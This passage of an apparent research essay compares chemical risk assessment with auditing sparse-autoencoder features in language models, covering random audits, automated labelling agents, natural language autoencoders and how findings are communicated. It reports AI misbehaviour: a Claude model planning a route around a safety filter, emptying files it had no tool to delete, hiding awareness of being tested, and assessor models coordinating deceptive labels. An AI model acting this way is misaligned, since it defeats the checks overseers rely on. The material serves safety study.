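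Letting other people add to the list helps. The FDA plans to invite the public to nominate chemicals, and an AI developer could invite outside researchers and users to nominate behaviours. Anthropic also adds features noticed in real transcripts, which helps, but only with transcripts that someone already had a reason to study. A developer can find out what all these methods miss only by testing some features that nobody had a reason to choose.

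### A random audit

Suppose a developer draws 3,000 features at random from the 11.7 million live ones, runs the hazard test on each, and finds no hazards. By the same calculation as for the threshold, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of the live features are hazardous. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of features tested. It still allows for about 11,700 hazardous features among the 11.7 million.

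A larger sample helps only in proportion to its size. Testing 6,000 features with no hazards would lower the limit to about 5,850.

The figure also assumes that the test catches every hazardous feature. If it catches only half, 3,000 clean results are compatible with twice as many hazardous features, or about 23,400. False alarms are easier to deal with. If the test wrongly fails 1% of harmless features, about 30 of the 3,000 will need a second test with fresh continuations.

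To get a more useful limit, an auditor could sample activations instead of features, so that frequently active features are more likely to come up. With 300 features active on each token, a 500-token response contains 150,000 activations. If 3,000 random activations all came from harmless features, up to 0.1% of activations could still come from hazardous ones, which is 150 per response. Many of those might be too weak to matter, but the audit couldn't show that.

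A random audit is therefore a poor way to certify a model, but it is useful for checking the ranking. If the audit finds a hazardous feature, the developer can look up where it was ranked. A feature near the top would have been tested soon anyway, but one near the bottom is evidence that the ranking is missing something. That feature's label, effects and neighbours may suggest what to search for next.

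### Dividing the effort

No source gives a tested rule for dividing effort between ranked and randomly chosen features. A reasonable starting point would be 70% of tests on ranked features and 30% on random ones, adjusted after each round.

Suppose a developer can run 10,000 hazard tests on a new model. It tests the 7,000 top-ranked features and finds that 5% of them, or 350, are hazardous. It uses the other 3,000 tests to audit randomly chosen features. If it had tested the next 3,000 features in the ranking instead, the share that were hazardous would probably have been lower than at the top. If that share were 2%, the developer would be forgoing 60 hazards to do the audit.

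If the random tests find three hazards, the best estimate is that 0.1% of the dictionary, or 11,700 features, is hazardous, with a 95% range of about 2,400 to 34,000. Even at the low end, the 350 hazards from the ranked list would be only about one in seven of the total. Without the audit, the developer might have concluded from the 350 confirmed hazards that it had found most of them.

The 7,000 ranked tests should cover features found by several search methods. A developer could divide the tests among features from a concept list, features whose activation rose most during training, and features with high attribution in transcripts where the model misbehaved. If one method finds far more hazards than the others, the developer can give it a larger share next time, but dropping the others entirely would mean missing the hazards it can't find.

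If the random tests find nothing new for several rounds, the developer could cut their share to perhaps 10%. It should raise the share again when it substantially changes the training method or gives the model new tools, because the old rankings may no longer work.

This plan assumes that the rankings put hazardous features near the top. Some evidence supports this. Vetter and colleagues picked 126 features, most of them suspicious-looking, and one in five proved hazardous. But that sample was small and came from shortlists made after harmful fine-tuning, so the hazardous share of a list of 7,000 could be much lower than 5%. If the first few hundred ranked tests find no more hazards than the random tests, the developer should stop relying on that ranking.

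It also assumes that the dictionary contains the relevant hazards and that most of them act individually, though the developer could use some of its tests on groups of features.

Counting hazards treats them as roughly equally severe, which they may not be. If a dozen features in the whole dictionary could start a catastrophic act of sabotage, 3,000 random tests would have about a 0.3% chance of including any of them. So for harms that severe, it makes sense to keep testing targeted candidates even when the yield is far below 5%.

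## Automating the assessment

Running 10,000 hazard tests would cover less than 0.1% of the features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. However well a developer chooses those tests, most features will stay unassessed unless machines can assess features as well as detect them. Toxicologists have been trying to automate their testing since the late 2000s.

### Testing chemicals by robot

The US inventory of industrial chemicals listed about 85,000 substances in 2018 and was growing by roughly 400 a year, according to *Uncertainty quantification in ToxCast high throughput screening*. Animal studies are too slow and expensive to cover a list that long. In response, several US agencies founded a joint programme called Tox21, as *Cross-sectoral and cross-agency team science* describes, and the EPA runs an overlapping one called ToxCast.

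In Tox21 and ToxCast, machines expose cells or isolated proteins to a chemical at a range of concentrations and record any response. A test might show whether the chemical activates the receptor for oestrogen. *Modelling the Tox21 10 K chemical profiles for in vivo toxicity prediction* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2016) describes testing about 10,000 chemicals three times each at 15 concentrations, which produced more than 50 million data points. The total has since passed 122 million, from about 90 tests (*Analysis of in vitro profiling data of cosmetic ingredients*). EPA (2024) counts 9,559 chemicals and 623 tests in ToxCast, though not every chemical has gone through every test.

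A response in a dish doesn't reveal what dose would harm a person. To estimate that, toxicologists work out how much someone would have to swallow each day for their blood to reach the concentration at which cells responded, then compare this dose with actual exposure:

$$\text{equivalent dose} = \frac{\text{lowest active concentration}}{\text{blood concentration per unit of daily dose}} \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{\text{equivalent dose}}{\text{exposure}}$$

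Suppose cells respond at 1 micromole per litre, and a computer model predicts that a dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day produces a blood concentration of 2 micromoles per litre. The equivalent dose is then 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day. If people take in 0.0005 milligrams per kilogram a day, the ratio of the equivalent dose to their intake is 1,000, and the chemical can be assessed later than those with a ratio near 1, which should be assessed first.

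*Utility of In Vitro Bioactivity as a Lower Bound Estimate* (2019) compared equivalent doses from cell tests with the doses regulators would have taken from animal studies. For 400 of 448 chemicals (89%), the cell-based dose was lower, so a regulator who relied on it would have been at least as cautious. For most of the other 48, the two doses were within a factor of ten. Chemicals with structures typical of organophosphate and carbamate insecticides were overrepresented among those 48. These chemicals also have their own limit under the TTC.

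Passing this comparison shows that estimates are cautious but not that they are accurate, since an estimate that was always far too low would also have passed. Paul Friedman, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of New Approach Methods for the Assessment of Data Poor Chemicals*, applied a smaller set of tests to 200 chemicals, about half of them with little animal data. Where animal results existed, the cell-based doses were typically within a factor of 100 of them, in either direction. Paul Friedman and colleagues also accept criticisms that the 2019 comparison relied mostly on well-studied chemicals, many of them pesticides, and drew on more test data than a new chemical would have.

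Some of the disagreement may reflect the limits of animal studies, because Huang and colleagues found that models built on cell data predicted human toxicity better than animal toxicity. But cell tests also have clear gaps. *Application of in vitro new approach methodologies data to chemical risk assessment* (Kim and Choi, 2026) gives the example of liver cells that accumulate fat when exposed to a chemical. This alone doesn't show whether the chemical would damage a person's liver. A chemical that builds up in the body may also reach concentrations far above those tested in the laboratory.

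Kim and Choi report that several authorities accept cell-based tests for skin and eye irritation and skin allergies, where the route from chemical to harm is short and well understood. For cancer, birth defects and nerve damage, the tests mostly supplement other evidence. *Optimizing androgen receptor prioritization using high-throughput assay-based activity models* describes how the EPA uses ToxCast to set priorities, including for a list of about 10,200 substances that the agency may screen for effects on hormones. Health Canada's *Science approach document* goes somewhat further and proposes using the cell-based dose as a cautious substitute when a chemical has no animal data. For most serious harms, automation has so far helped regulators decide which chemicals to assess first more than it has replaced the assessment.

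### How a model writes and scores a label

Interpretability researchers have automated labelling more completely. OpenAI researchers devised the standard method in 2023 for single neurons, and others have since applied it to SAE features. Software runs the SAE over a large body of text, collects passages where a feature is active, and records the strength of its activation on each token. A language model then reads the passages and writes a description, such as "mentions of coffee".

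To score the description, a model reads it together with other passages and predicts how active the feature will be on each token, without seeing the real values. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations, so a perfect description would score 1 and a useless one about 0.

Weng and colleagues scored the labels of their safety features this way. Predicting a value for every token took very long answers, so they asked the model only whether the feature was active in each segment of a passage, which cut the cost of scoring by 55%. They also compared labels written by three models. DeepSeek-R1's labels scored 0.33 on average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.29 and QwQ-32B's 0.19. Weng and colleagues consider a feature interpretable if its label scores above 0.2, and between 43% and 80% of labels did, depending on which model wrote them. That threshold is lenient, since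 even a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in a feature's activation.

Even a high score shows only that the label predicts when the feature is active, not what the feature does.

### An agent that tests triggers and effects

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) introduced an AI agent called DAFI, for Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation. For each feature, DAFI writes separate descriptions of what triggers it, what it makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected.

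Each description has to pass a test. For the trigger, a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and near misses that shouldn't, and the description must be right for at least 80% of each. For the effect, the agent raises the feature and records which next words become more or less likely. The description gains credit for covering the promoted words and loses it for wrongly including suppressed ones. A language model then rates the proposed connection from 1 to 5, and 4 or higher passes. If a description fails, the agent gathers more evidence and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

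The agent can also look for triggers by putting every word in the model's vocabulary into a short template such as "The ___". This would probably have revealed that the Llama feature labelled "references to coffee" is also active on "coffin". Testing words close in meaning to coffee, such as "tea", would not have revealed this.

Liu and colleagues ran the agent on 250 features from a small Gemma 2 model. The descriptions of both trigger and effect passed for 215 of them. In 70.7% of those 215, the trigger and effect were different concepts, though most of these pairs were related. For example, one feature was active on tourism and promoted destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. In 7% of the 215, the trigger and effect had no evident connection. One of these features was active on the word "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

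Many of these differences would not mislead a reviewer, who could easily guess that a tourism feature might promote the names of resorts, but others might. For example, a public catalogue labels one feature "isolation and individualism". It is active on the word "alone", but raising it promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel". A reviewer looking for features that make a model hostile would have no reason to pick it from its label.

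The pass rate is much higher than the quarter of Gemma 2 features that met Liu and Deng's stricter standard. DAFI chooses the contexts in which it measures effects and has ten attempts to revise its description until a judge accepts it, so some descriptions may pass because of the repeated attempts. When a second model re-marked the results, its pass decisions matched the first model's in 87% of cases for effects and 80% for connections. Two researchers rated 40 features and agreed with the automatic verdict on the connection in 95% and 92.5% of cases.

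The agent's token use gives a rough estimate of the cost of labeling a whole dictionary. The table applies the per-feature figures from Liu and colleagues to the 11.7 million live features of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary and assumes a price of $1 per million tokens, though real prices vary widely between models. SAGE is an earlier agent that describes only what triggers a feature, and Token Change is a simpler method that describes only a feature's effects.

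| Method | Tokens per feature | Tokens for the dictionary | Cost at the assumed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Change | 4,840 | 57 billion | $57,000 |
| DAFI | 758,000 | 8.9 trillion | $8.9 million |
| SAGE | 796,000 | 9.3 trillion | $9.3 million |
| Claude Code, with no limit on tokens | 13.3 million | 156 trillion | $156 million |

Paying people $70 an hour to review every feature for ten minutes would cost about $137 million. DAFI would be much cheaper and would also run experiments, which a reviewer could not do in ten minutes. The agent also improves with practice. After it had worked through 120 features and saved the successful revisions, the share of new features on which all three descriptions passed rose from 58% to 92%.

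### Labels that pass when they shouldn't

In automated labelling, one language model usually writes the label, and the same model or another scores it. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a tool that lets people check this process and find out why a label failed. The model that wrote the label may have missed a pattern in spelling or context. The SAE may also be at fault, if the feature is active on texts with nothing in common or if two features divide one concept arbitrarily.

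One test used 16,384 features from a larger Gemma 2 model. Three language models had labelled every feature, and each label had three scores. Three experts then spent about two hours each judging features by hand, while a classifier learned from their decisions and sorted the rest. Across the three sessions, between 45% and 51% of features were classed as well explained, and most of the others as having no coherent pattern.

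Those percentages are less reliable than the sample of 16,384 suggests. Each expert categorised only about 100 features by hand, and the classifier did poorly on a reference set of 233 features that one of the researchers had labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The reference set was hard because the tool was designed to show the experts ambiguous cases. But even the combined judgements of all three experts scored only 0.62 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

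Some features had no coherent pattern according to the reference set. A simple rule based on the automatic scores still accepted 58% of them as well explained. A developer who kept only the labels with good scores would therefore keep many that describe no coherent pattern.

A reviewer who examines one feature at a time can also miss gaps like those caused by feature absorption. One expert found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Both features had accurate labels, and the expert saw the gap only when comparing them.

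People also make mistakes in this process. One of the experts tended to read the language models' descriptions before the example texts, and later reversed three decisions that those descriptions had influenced.

### Turning activity into prose

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, do not use a dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how each one is built from two copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbaliser, takes the internal activity for one token, which is a list of numbers, and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the numbers from that description alone.

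Training has two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarises what a model would probably be representing at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the model's activity, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activity from the summaries. At this point the pair can usually account for 30% to 40% of the variance in the activity. In the second stage, the verbaliser writes its own descriptions and receives a higher reward when the reconstructor rebuilds the activity more accurately, while the reconstructor keeps learning from those descriptions. This raises the share of variance explained to between 60% and 80%.

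The reward depends on reconstruction, not truth, so the two halves could in principle develop a private code. Some early runs that skipped the first stage produced garbled text that could still be used for reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the finished versions by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

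They also checked the descriptions using five tests with known answers, such as whether a description revealed a user's occupation when the text implied it. Results improved during training for all three Claude models they tried, though sometimes only a little. On one classification test, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions included "Russian" well before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka, as though the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples.

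In another case, they rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that, and a separate analysis with SAE features supported this.

The team also sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and had a grader check the descriptions for signs that the model knew it was being tested. The rate exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. The grader flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work, both conversations about designing evaluations. But in a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the model mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions did, apparently because 50 tokens were too few to catch a brief remark.

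The descriptions often contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred over neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check claims about the text the model had read, but they have no such check for claims about what the model was thinking, which an auditor most wants to know.

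### A backlog of claims

A developer who uses this method no longer has millions of features to label, but the number of descriptions grows without limit with each new transcript. Each description contains four or five statements and runs to about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a thousand-token transcript would produce 4,000 to 5,000 statements in about half a million tokens of prose.

Features also have the advantage that once researchers have tested one, they can use the result every time it is active in the same version of the model. If a statement is instead written afresh for each token, researchers can't reuse an earlier assessment until they show that two statements, such as "the user is probably Russian" and "a non-native speaker from Moscow", describe the same thing inside the model.

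This matters much less to an auditor investigating one incident. The auditor can read the descriptions around the worrying act, form a hypothesis and test it by other means, as Anthropic did with the language switching. Language models can also search many descriptions for a single theme. The method reduces the work of investigating a known problem, but it does not give developers a list they could finish assessing.

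The choice of layer can also hide a problem completely. In the test with a planted motivation, descriptions from just before the model's midpoint reliably helped the investigator, but SAEs did not. Descriptions from two thirds of the way through the model mentioned some of its odd habits but not the motivation behind them.

### Why hazard is harder to automate

AI assessors may well catch up on labelling the features that interpretability methods detect. Labelling is already affordable, agents are getting better at it, and software can immediately test each label by comparing the activations predicted from it with the feature's real activations.

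Cost might not prevent automated hazard testing for long either. Running the hazard test on the whole dictionary would take about 25 billion continuations. At 500 tokens each and the same assumed price, generating them would cost about $12 million. Using realistic agent sessions of 10,000 tokens would raise the cost to about $250 million, excluding any controls. That is a lot of money, but the largest developers could afford it.

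An automated assessor's verdicts are hard to check. Toxicologists could judge their cell tests against results from animal tests on 448 chemicals. Interpretability researchers have far fewer features with a known effect on harmful behaviour. OpenAI found ten in GPT-4o, and Vetter and colleagues found 25 in open models. Nearly all of these concern one kind of harm, a general tendency to give malicious answers. An assessor that recognised every one of them might still be useless at finding features that make an agent hide its mistakes.

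Agents like DAFI measure effects on the next word well, but these effects are only loosely connected to harm, much as a change in liver cells may or may not lead to injury.

Toxicologists partly avoided the problem by treating any response as a warning, and a developer could try the same. For each feature, the developer would divide the lowest steering strength that noticeably changes the model's output by the highest activation the feature reaches in use. If the ratio were 100, assessing the feature could wait, because its highest activation would be only a hundredth of the strength needed to noticeably change the output. But most features help to produce the output, so most might have ratios near or below 1, and the developer could then postpone assessing very few of them.

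Automated verdicts are likely to be trustworthy first where software can check the outcome, such as whether a program contains a buffer overflow or whether a file has been deleted. Deception is much harder to assess because a grader has to know what the model believed when it wrote a false sentence. For harms like deception, researchers can plant a fault in a model so that they know the correct answer, but a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by itself.

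### Checking the assessor

Even a good assessor would produce mostly false alarms if hazardous features are rare. Suppose 0.1% of the 11.7 million live features are hazardous, and an AI assessor correctly classifies 95% of the hazardous features and 95% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 11,100 hazardous features along with 584,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct. It would also miss nearly 600 hazardous features.

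A second assessor could help a great deal if it made its mistakes independently of the first. If it were also equally accurate, more than a quarter of the features that both flagged would be hazardous. An assessor that made the same mistakes as the first would add no information. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors probably overlap, which makes agreement between two of them weaker evidence than agreement between independent assessors.

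An assessor might also mislead people deliberately. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which language models coordinated to write deceptive labels. The risk is greatest when a developer uses a model to assess its own features or those of a close relative. A verbaliser is an extreme case, since it starts as a copy of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it may report honestly even when the original model would not, because its reward depends on describing the activity fully. Their hope is reasonable, but they have not shown that it holds for a model trying to deceive them.

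Developers could estimate how often an assessor misses hazardous features by adding known ones to the queue, unlabelled, and counting how many the assessor catches. Chemists test their methods in a similar way, by adding known samples. The added features must not be ones the assessor could recognise from published papers. For a similar reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their automated investigator because it had no knowledge of the paper that described the planted motivation.

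The number of known samples limits what such a check can prove. If an assessor caught all 35 hazardous features from GPT-4o and the open models, its true miss rate could still be about 8%. At that rate, it could wrongly clear more than 900 hazardous features in a dictionary that contains 11,700.

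## Saying what a finding means

Whether a researcher or an AI assessor tests a feature, someone still has to explain the result to people who will never look at the data. In his 1984 address, Hutt told analytical chemists that it had never been enough for them to determine what food contains, and that explaining a result's significance to the public was "equally important". He expected explanation to work, because "knowledge breeds understanding and acceptance". Since then, public agencies have developed careful wording for trace findings, and psychologists have tested how people react to news of them. The experiments support only part of Hutt's optimism.

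### Official wording for traces

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) looks for environmental chemicals in Americans' blood and urine. CDC warns in *Interpretation of the Data*, which accompanies the results, that measuring a chemical in someone's body "does not mean, by itself, that the chemical causes disease". To find out whether a level is harmful, researchers have to study people's health at different levels of exposure. They have done this for lead, but many other chemicals need more research. CDC hopes its measurements will help researchers decide which to study first.

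CDC's *Biomonitoring* also states that, for most chemicals, nobody knows whether low exposures affect health. Without that statement, the warning could sound reassuring.

A result of "not detected" needs as much explanation. Smith (1991), in *Regional Guidance on Handling Chemical Concentration Data Near the Detection Limit*, told people assessing hazardous waste sites that leaving out the detection limit was wrong "both technically and ethically". Smith's example is trichloroethene, an industrial solvent. If a laboratory finds none in drinking water using a method with a detection limit of 50 parts per billion, the water could still pose an unacceptable risk, whereas the same result with a limit of 0.05 parts per billion shows that the risk is acceptable.

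EPA's *Detection Limits Best Practices Guide* (2025) applies this principle to reporting water-quality data. When a laboratory does not detect a substance, it leaves the result blank, enters "Not Detected" in a separate field, and gives the type, value and unit of the detection limit. Laboratories may enter an estimate such as half the limit, but the agency discourages this because later analysts could mistake the estimate for a measurement.

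Another entry covers amounts that a laboratory can detect but not measure precisely. In one example, the detection limit for mercury is 0.009 milligrams per kilogram, and precise measurement requires at least 0.023. The laboratory reports 0.013 and marks it "Estimated".

Agencies sometimes need a number for undetected amounts to calculate an average. According to CDC's *Limit of Detection*, the agency uses the limit divided by √2, which is about 0.071 for a limit of 0.10. It gives no average if more than 40% of results fall below the limit. Smith recommends half the limit, or 0.05, when a chemical may well be present, and zero only when there is good reason to think it is absent. An average therefore depends partly on the substitution rule, which the report should state.

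A technical brief from the Royal Society of Chemistry recommends recording results as measured, even when negative. Suppose three measurements of clean water give −2, 0 and 2. Their average is 0, which is correct. If the laboratory changes the −2 to 0, the average becomes 0.67 and the water looks contaminated. The same could happen in steering experiments. By chance, some harmless features will seem to reduce harm slightly and others to increase it, so a researcher who counted every reduction as zero would make these features look hazardous on average.

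The table adapts these entries to the hazard test for features, using invented results.

| Outcome | Laboratory's entry | Entry for a feature |
|---|---|---|
| No test | None | Not tested |
| Nothing found | "Not detected", with the limit | No harmful acts in 100 continuations, so the rate could still be about 3% |
| Found, but imprecisely measured | An amount marked "estimated" | 12 harmful acts in 100, compared with 1 for random features, so the rate is probably between 6% and 20% |
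| Measured well | The amount | 1,200 harmful acts in 10,000, so the rate is probably between 11% and 13% |

### How people react to news of a trace

Many readers do not know that the law allows pesticide residues in food. In a survey by BfR, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, 70% of respondents thought the law allowed none. They would take news of a residue well below the legal limit to mean that something illegal had happened.

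Claassen, Hartmann and Wuijts (2021), in *How to Address Consumers' Concerns and Information Needs*, tested whether better wording could help. They first interviewed members of the public about drinking water and compared the answers with what experts thought people needed to know. Some people believed that safe water contains no contaminants, and many did not understand what a contaminant being present below a safety limit means. The researchers then rewrote a Dutch government web page about GenX, one of the PFAS, to address such misunderstandings.

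In May 2020, 510 Dutch adults read the original page, the new one, or the new one with an infographic about how experts assess risks. About half lived in the south-west, where GenX had been found in tap water. Before reading, their average concern about carcinogens in their water was 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. Afterwards it was about 2.4 among those who read the original page and 2.2 among those who read the new one, with or without the infographic. The new wording therefore reduced the increase by roughly a quarter.

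Concern about bacteria and other microorganisms rose too, although the news was about a chemical. The new wording had no significant effect on whether people accepted the official limits or on how they said they used tap water.

A more general explanation had a clearer effect in *Addressing Chemophobia* (Saleh, Bearth and Siegrist, 2020), which randomly assigned 448 Swiss adults to watch one of three short videos. One explained basic toxicology, including the principle that any chemical can be toxic at a high enough dose. Another showed how useful chemicals are in everyday life, and the third, the control, was about black holes. On a six-point scale, fear of chemicals averaged 2.57 after the toxicology video, 3.06 after the one about benefits and 3.07 after the control. People who watched the video about benefits felt more positive about chemicals but were no less afraid of them.

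The participants were 62 years old on average, and the researchers measured their fear only once, just after the video. Less fear also doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. Viewers of the toxicology video answered more questions about general principles correctly (5.0 out of 7, compared with 3.9 in the control group), but the researchers didn't test whether they could tell a dangerous exposure from a harmless one. Someone who learned only that small doses are usually safe might worry too little about PFOA.

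Comparisons can give readers a sense of scale. Tobias (2016), in *Communication About Micropollutants in Drinking Water*, gave 12 groups of people in Zurich information about traces of micropollutants in their water, presented in different ways. Comparing people's intake of a substance from water with their intake from food had the fewest negative effects. A developer could similarly report that a deception feature was about as active in a worrying transcript as it usually is on a crime novel. But a comparison chosen only to reassure people would be misleading, because a feature can be equally active in both texts and do harm in only one.

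*Persistent, Mobile, Toxic* (Suffill, Vaupotič and colleagues, 2026) is the study most relevant to feature labels. The researchers showed 328 people an invented toothpaste or household cleaner, first without a warning label and then with labels describing a chemical in it as persistent, mobile, toxic or some combination of these. For the cleaner, "toxic" alone raised concern by 2.15 points on a seven-point scale, and "mobile" alone raised it by 1.40. All three words together raised it by about 2.7 points, so one frightening word was enough for most of the increase. For the toothpaste, "toxic" alone raised concern by 2.66 points.

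Telling people that a finding concerns only a hazard may not help much. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a report for European food regulators, describes an experiment by Freudenstein and colleagues on short texts about mobile phones. Some texts only identified a possible hazard, while others assessed the risk. Most readers took both kinds as risk assessments, partly because the hazard texts often used the word "risk".

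None of these experiments was about AI, and people may react differently to a deception feature in a chatbot than to a solvent in their water. A similar experiment with feature labels would be cheap to run. Until someone runs one, it would be sensible to assume readers will remember the label but not the caveat.

### How a finding changes in the telling

A claim about a feature usually begins with texts on which the feature is active. Someone labels those texts, someone else uses the label to describe what the model was doing, and others repeat the description. The meaning can shift at any of these steps, including in the original paper.

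Templeton and colleagues, for example, labelled one feature "Treacherous turns". In AI safety, a treacherous turn is when an AI system cooperates with people while it is weak and turns against them once it is strong enough to succeed. The example texts shown with the label describe more ordinary betrayals. In one, a company uses bait-and-switch tactics to buy another company; in another, a website introduces advertising after coming to dominate its market; and in a third, a prosecutor breaks a promise once the defendant has admitted the charges.

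The label is defensible, because these texts describe people or companies who betray others' trust once they have the advantage. But "breaking a promise after gaining the advantage" would fit them just as well and wouldn't suggest that the model was planning a rebellion. A feature labelled "Influence / manipulation" has a similar problem. One of its top examples is a question from someone working from home about how to stay visible to their boss.

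The second example is the "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" feature in Claude Mythos Preview, which was active when the model emptied files that it had no tool to delete. To explain why training on this episode might be risky, Anthropic wrote that the model "internally represents" working around the missing tool as "morally wrong". This claim goes further than the evidence, because the label describes the texts on which the feature is most active, and the published account of this episode includes no experiment showing that the feature affected the model's decision or represented a judgement about its own action. The feature might respond to any workaround of the kind that people in stories feel bad about.

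The researchers also found the episode by filtering for unusually high activations of chosen features, so some striking matches between labels and events were likely. Shortening the account to "Claude felt guilty" would move it even further from the evidence. It would be more accurate to say "a feature that is most active on texts about guilt was active while the model considered a workaround".

Anthropic still had a good reason to look at the episode, since its concern about the training does not depend on whether the model feels anything.

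In another case from the same system card, two interpretability methods gave different impressions of the same act. A safety filter stopped Claude Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed with the filter, then planned a way around it. The model would leave the setting out of the script, provide a place to add it, and write a comment telling the user to add it when starting the program. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active as the model wrote the comment, although the comment mentioned none of them.

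The filter also blocked the second attempt, and the model then wrote a clean script. Written descriptions of the model's activity, produced by an early form of natural language autoencoder, suggested that it regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the model getting around a check but didn't show that it thought this was wrong. Someone with only the labels might report that the model knew it was breaking the rules and tried to hide it.

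### Emotions and consciousness

Labels are most likely to mislead when they describe mental states. If an emotion vector such as "frustration" is active during a task, the model's activity partly resembles its activity on stories about frustrated characters. Saying that the model "was frustrated" is a further claim, about the model's own state. Peiris argues that the vector might instead track a situation that would frustrate a person.

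Anthropic says in the system card that it is "deeply uncertain" whether Claude has experiences that matter morally. But it also writes that Claude Mythos Preview appears to be "the most psychologically settled model we have trained", and speculates that the model's "desire" to accomplish the user's goals outweighed its assessment of the risks. It is understandable that commentators use psychological language when the developer uses it too.

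Naming a vector after an emotion can be useful. "Frustration vector" is much easier to remember than a number, and it helps researchers predict which texts will activate the vector. The name may also describe the vector's function, if the vector affects the model's behaviour somewhat as frustration would affect a person's. Researchers can test this by steering, and the name is sometimes a poor guide, since raising the "frustration" vector made destructive acts less common. Writers can use the name accurately by saying that the vector was active, not that the model was frustrated.

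Features about consciousness need the same care. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet questions about itself and listed the most active features, leaving out those also active on a similar question about the weather. The remaining features included ones about robots, destructive AI, consciousness, emotions, entrapment and ghosts.

The team warned that such activity does not mean the model is conscious or has malicious goals. A model may use features for emotions when it writes that it has no emotions, and features for dangerous AI when it explains that its developers trained it to be harmless. Trapped minds and killer robots are also common in human writing about AI, so a model trained on much of that writing could connect questions about AI with those ideas whether or not it was conscious. The list is therefore very weak evidence of consciousness, though it doesn't show that the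 model lacks it.

### Publishing features that nobody has assessed

The best reason to publish unassessed features is that other people can then find mistakes. Ronge and colleagues were working with a public SAE, so they could show that a "coffee" feature was also active on "coffin". Templeton and colleagues published both the "Treacherous turns" label and its examples, so readers can compare them. The team also provides a random sample of each feature's activations, which helps because the strongest examples often make a feature look more consistent than it is. For one general harm feature, the team left out the link to the texts because the texts were unpleasant, so readers can't check the label against them.

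Publishing can also help researchers decide what to assess. CDC, for example, reports exposures to chemicals before anyone knows their effects. If it waited for health studies, researchers would have less information about which studies to do first.

The main argument against publication is that a long list of alarming labels is misleading even if every label is accurate. Any model trained on a wide range of text will have features for murder, fraud and betrayal, and listing only those would make it sound monstrous. If one "toxic" label can double someone's concern about a household cleaner, a list of several hundred such labels would probably frighten people without showing how the model behaves. A developer that published such a list might also look more dangerous than a competitor that had never examined its model, which would discourage the openness that Hutt wanted.

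Publication could also help people misuse some models. Anyone who can run a model on their own computer could suppress the features listed as strengthening refusals. The risk is smaller for a model like Claude, because outsiders have no access to its internal activity.

Publishing features is useful mostly because of the evidence, and it causes confusion mainly when the names are separated from that evidence. Developers should therefore publish each feature with its example texts, a provisional label and a note on what has been tested, rather than lists of names alone. They could make an exception for features that would make an openly available model much easier to misuse. A journalist could still copy the names into a list, but other people could quickly check the list against the evidence.

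If a developer describes features without evidence of harm as having "no known safety relevance", people will take this to mean that the features are safe. But the phrase is also true of features nobody has tested. If a developer tested 3,000 of the 11.7 million live features in a dictionary and found no hazards, the phrase would apply equally to those 3,000 and to the 11,697,000 untested ones. For decades, a regulator could have said much the same about PFOA, before learning that it was harmful.

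One reply is that the alternatives mislead people too. Writing "safety unknown" beside millions of features for commas and French verbs would suggest a danger that probably isn't there, and readers would soon ignore the warning. That is a fair point about a press release, but a database can easily record "not tested" separately from "no effect found" and give the size of the test for the latter. A public summary could state that the developer tested 3,000 of 11.7 million features and found no hazards among them, which would show how much remained untested without a warning on every feature.

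### A form for reporting one feature

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers decide who their findings are for and what those people could do with them. A developer fixing a fault may need the details of a single feature, while a policymaker usually needs a summary of the whole system. A short form could serve both if it presented the evidence together with its limits.

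The form below is filled in for the "unsafe code" feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. This feature is different from the similarly labeled one in Claude Mythos Preview.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Which feature is it? | Number 570621 in the dictionary of 1,048,576 features, from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet |
| How did researchers find it? | They trained an SAE on the model's activity, then picked out features with a plausible connection to harm |
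| How many features did they search? | About 1.03 million live features in this dictionary, with no published count of how many they inspected |
| How confident is the label? | Level 3 on the five-level scale, because it fits the texts with the strongest activations |
| When is it active? | On security vulnerabilities in code and on images of people bypassing security measures; its frequency in ordinary use is not reported |
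| What is the causal evidence? | At five times its highest observed activation, the model wrote code with a buffer overflow and failed to free memory, while the unsteered model did not |
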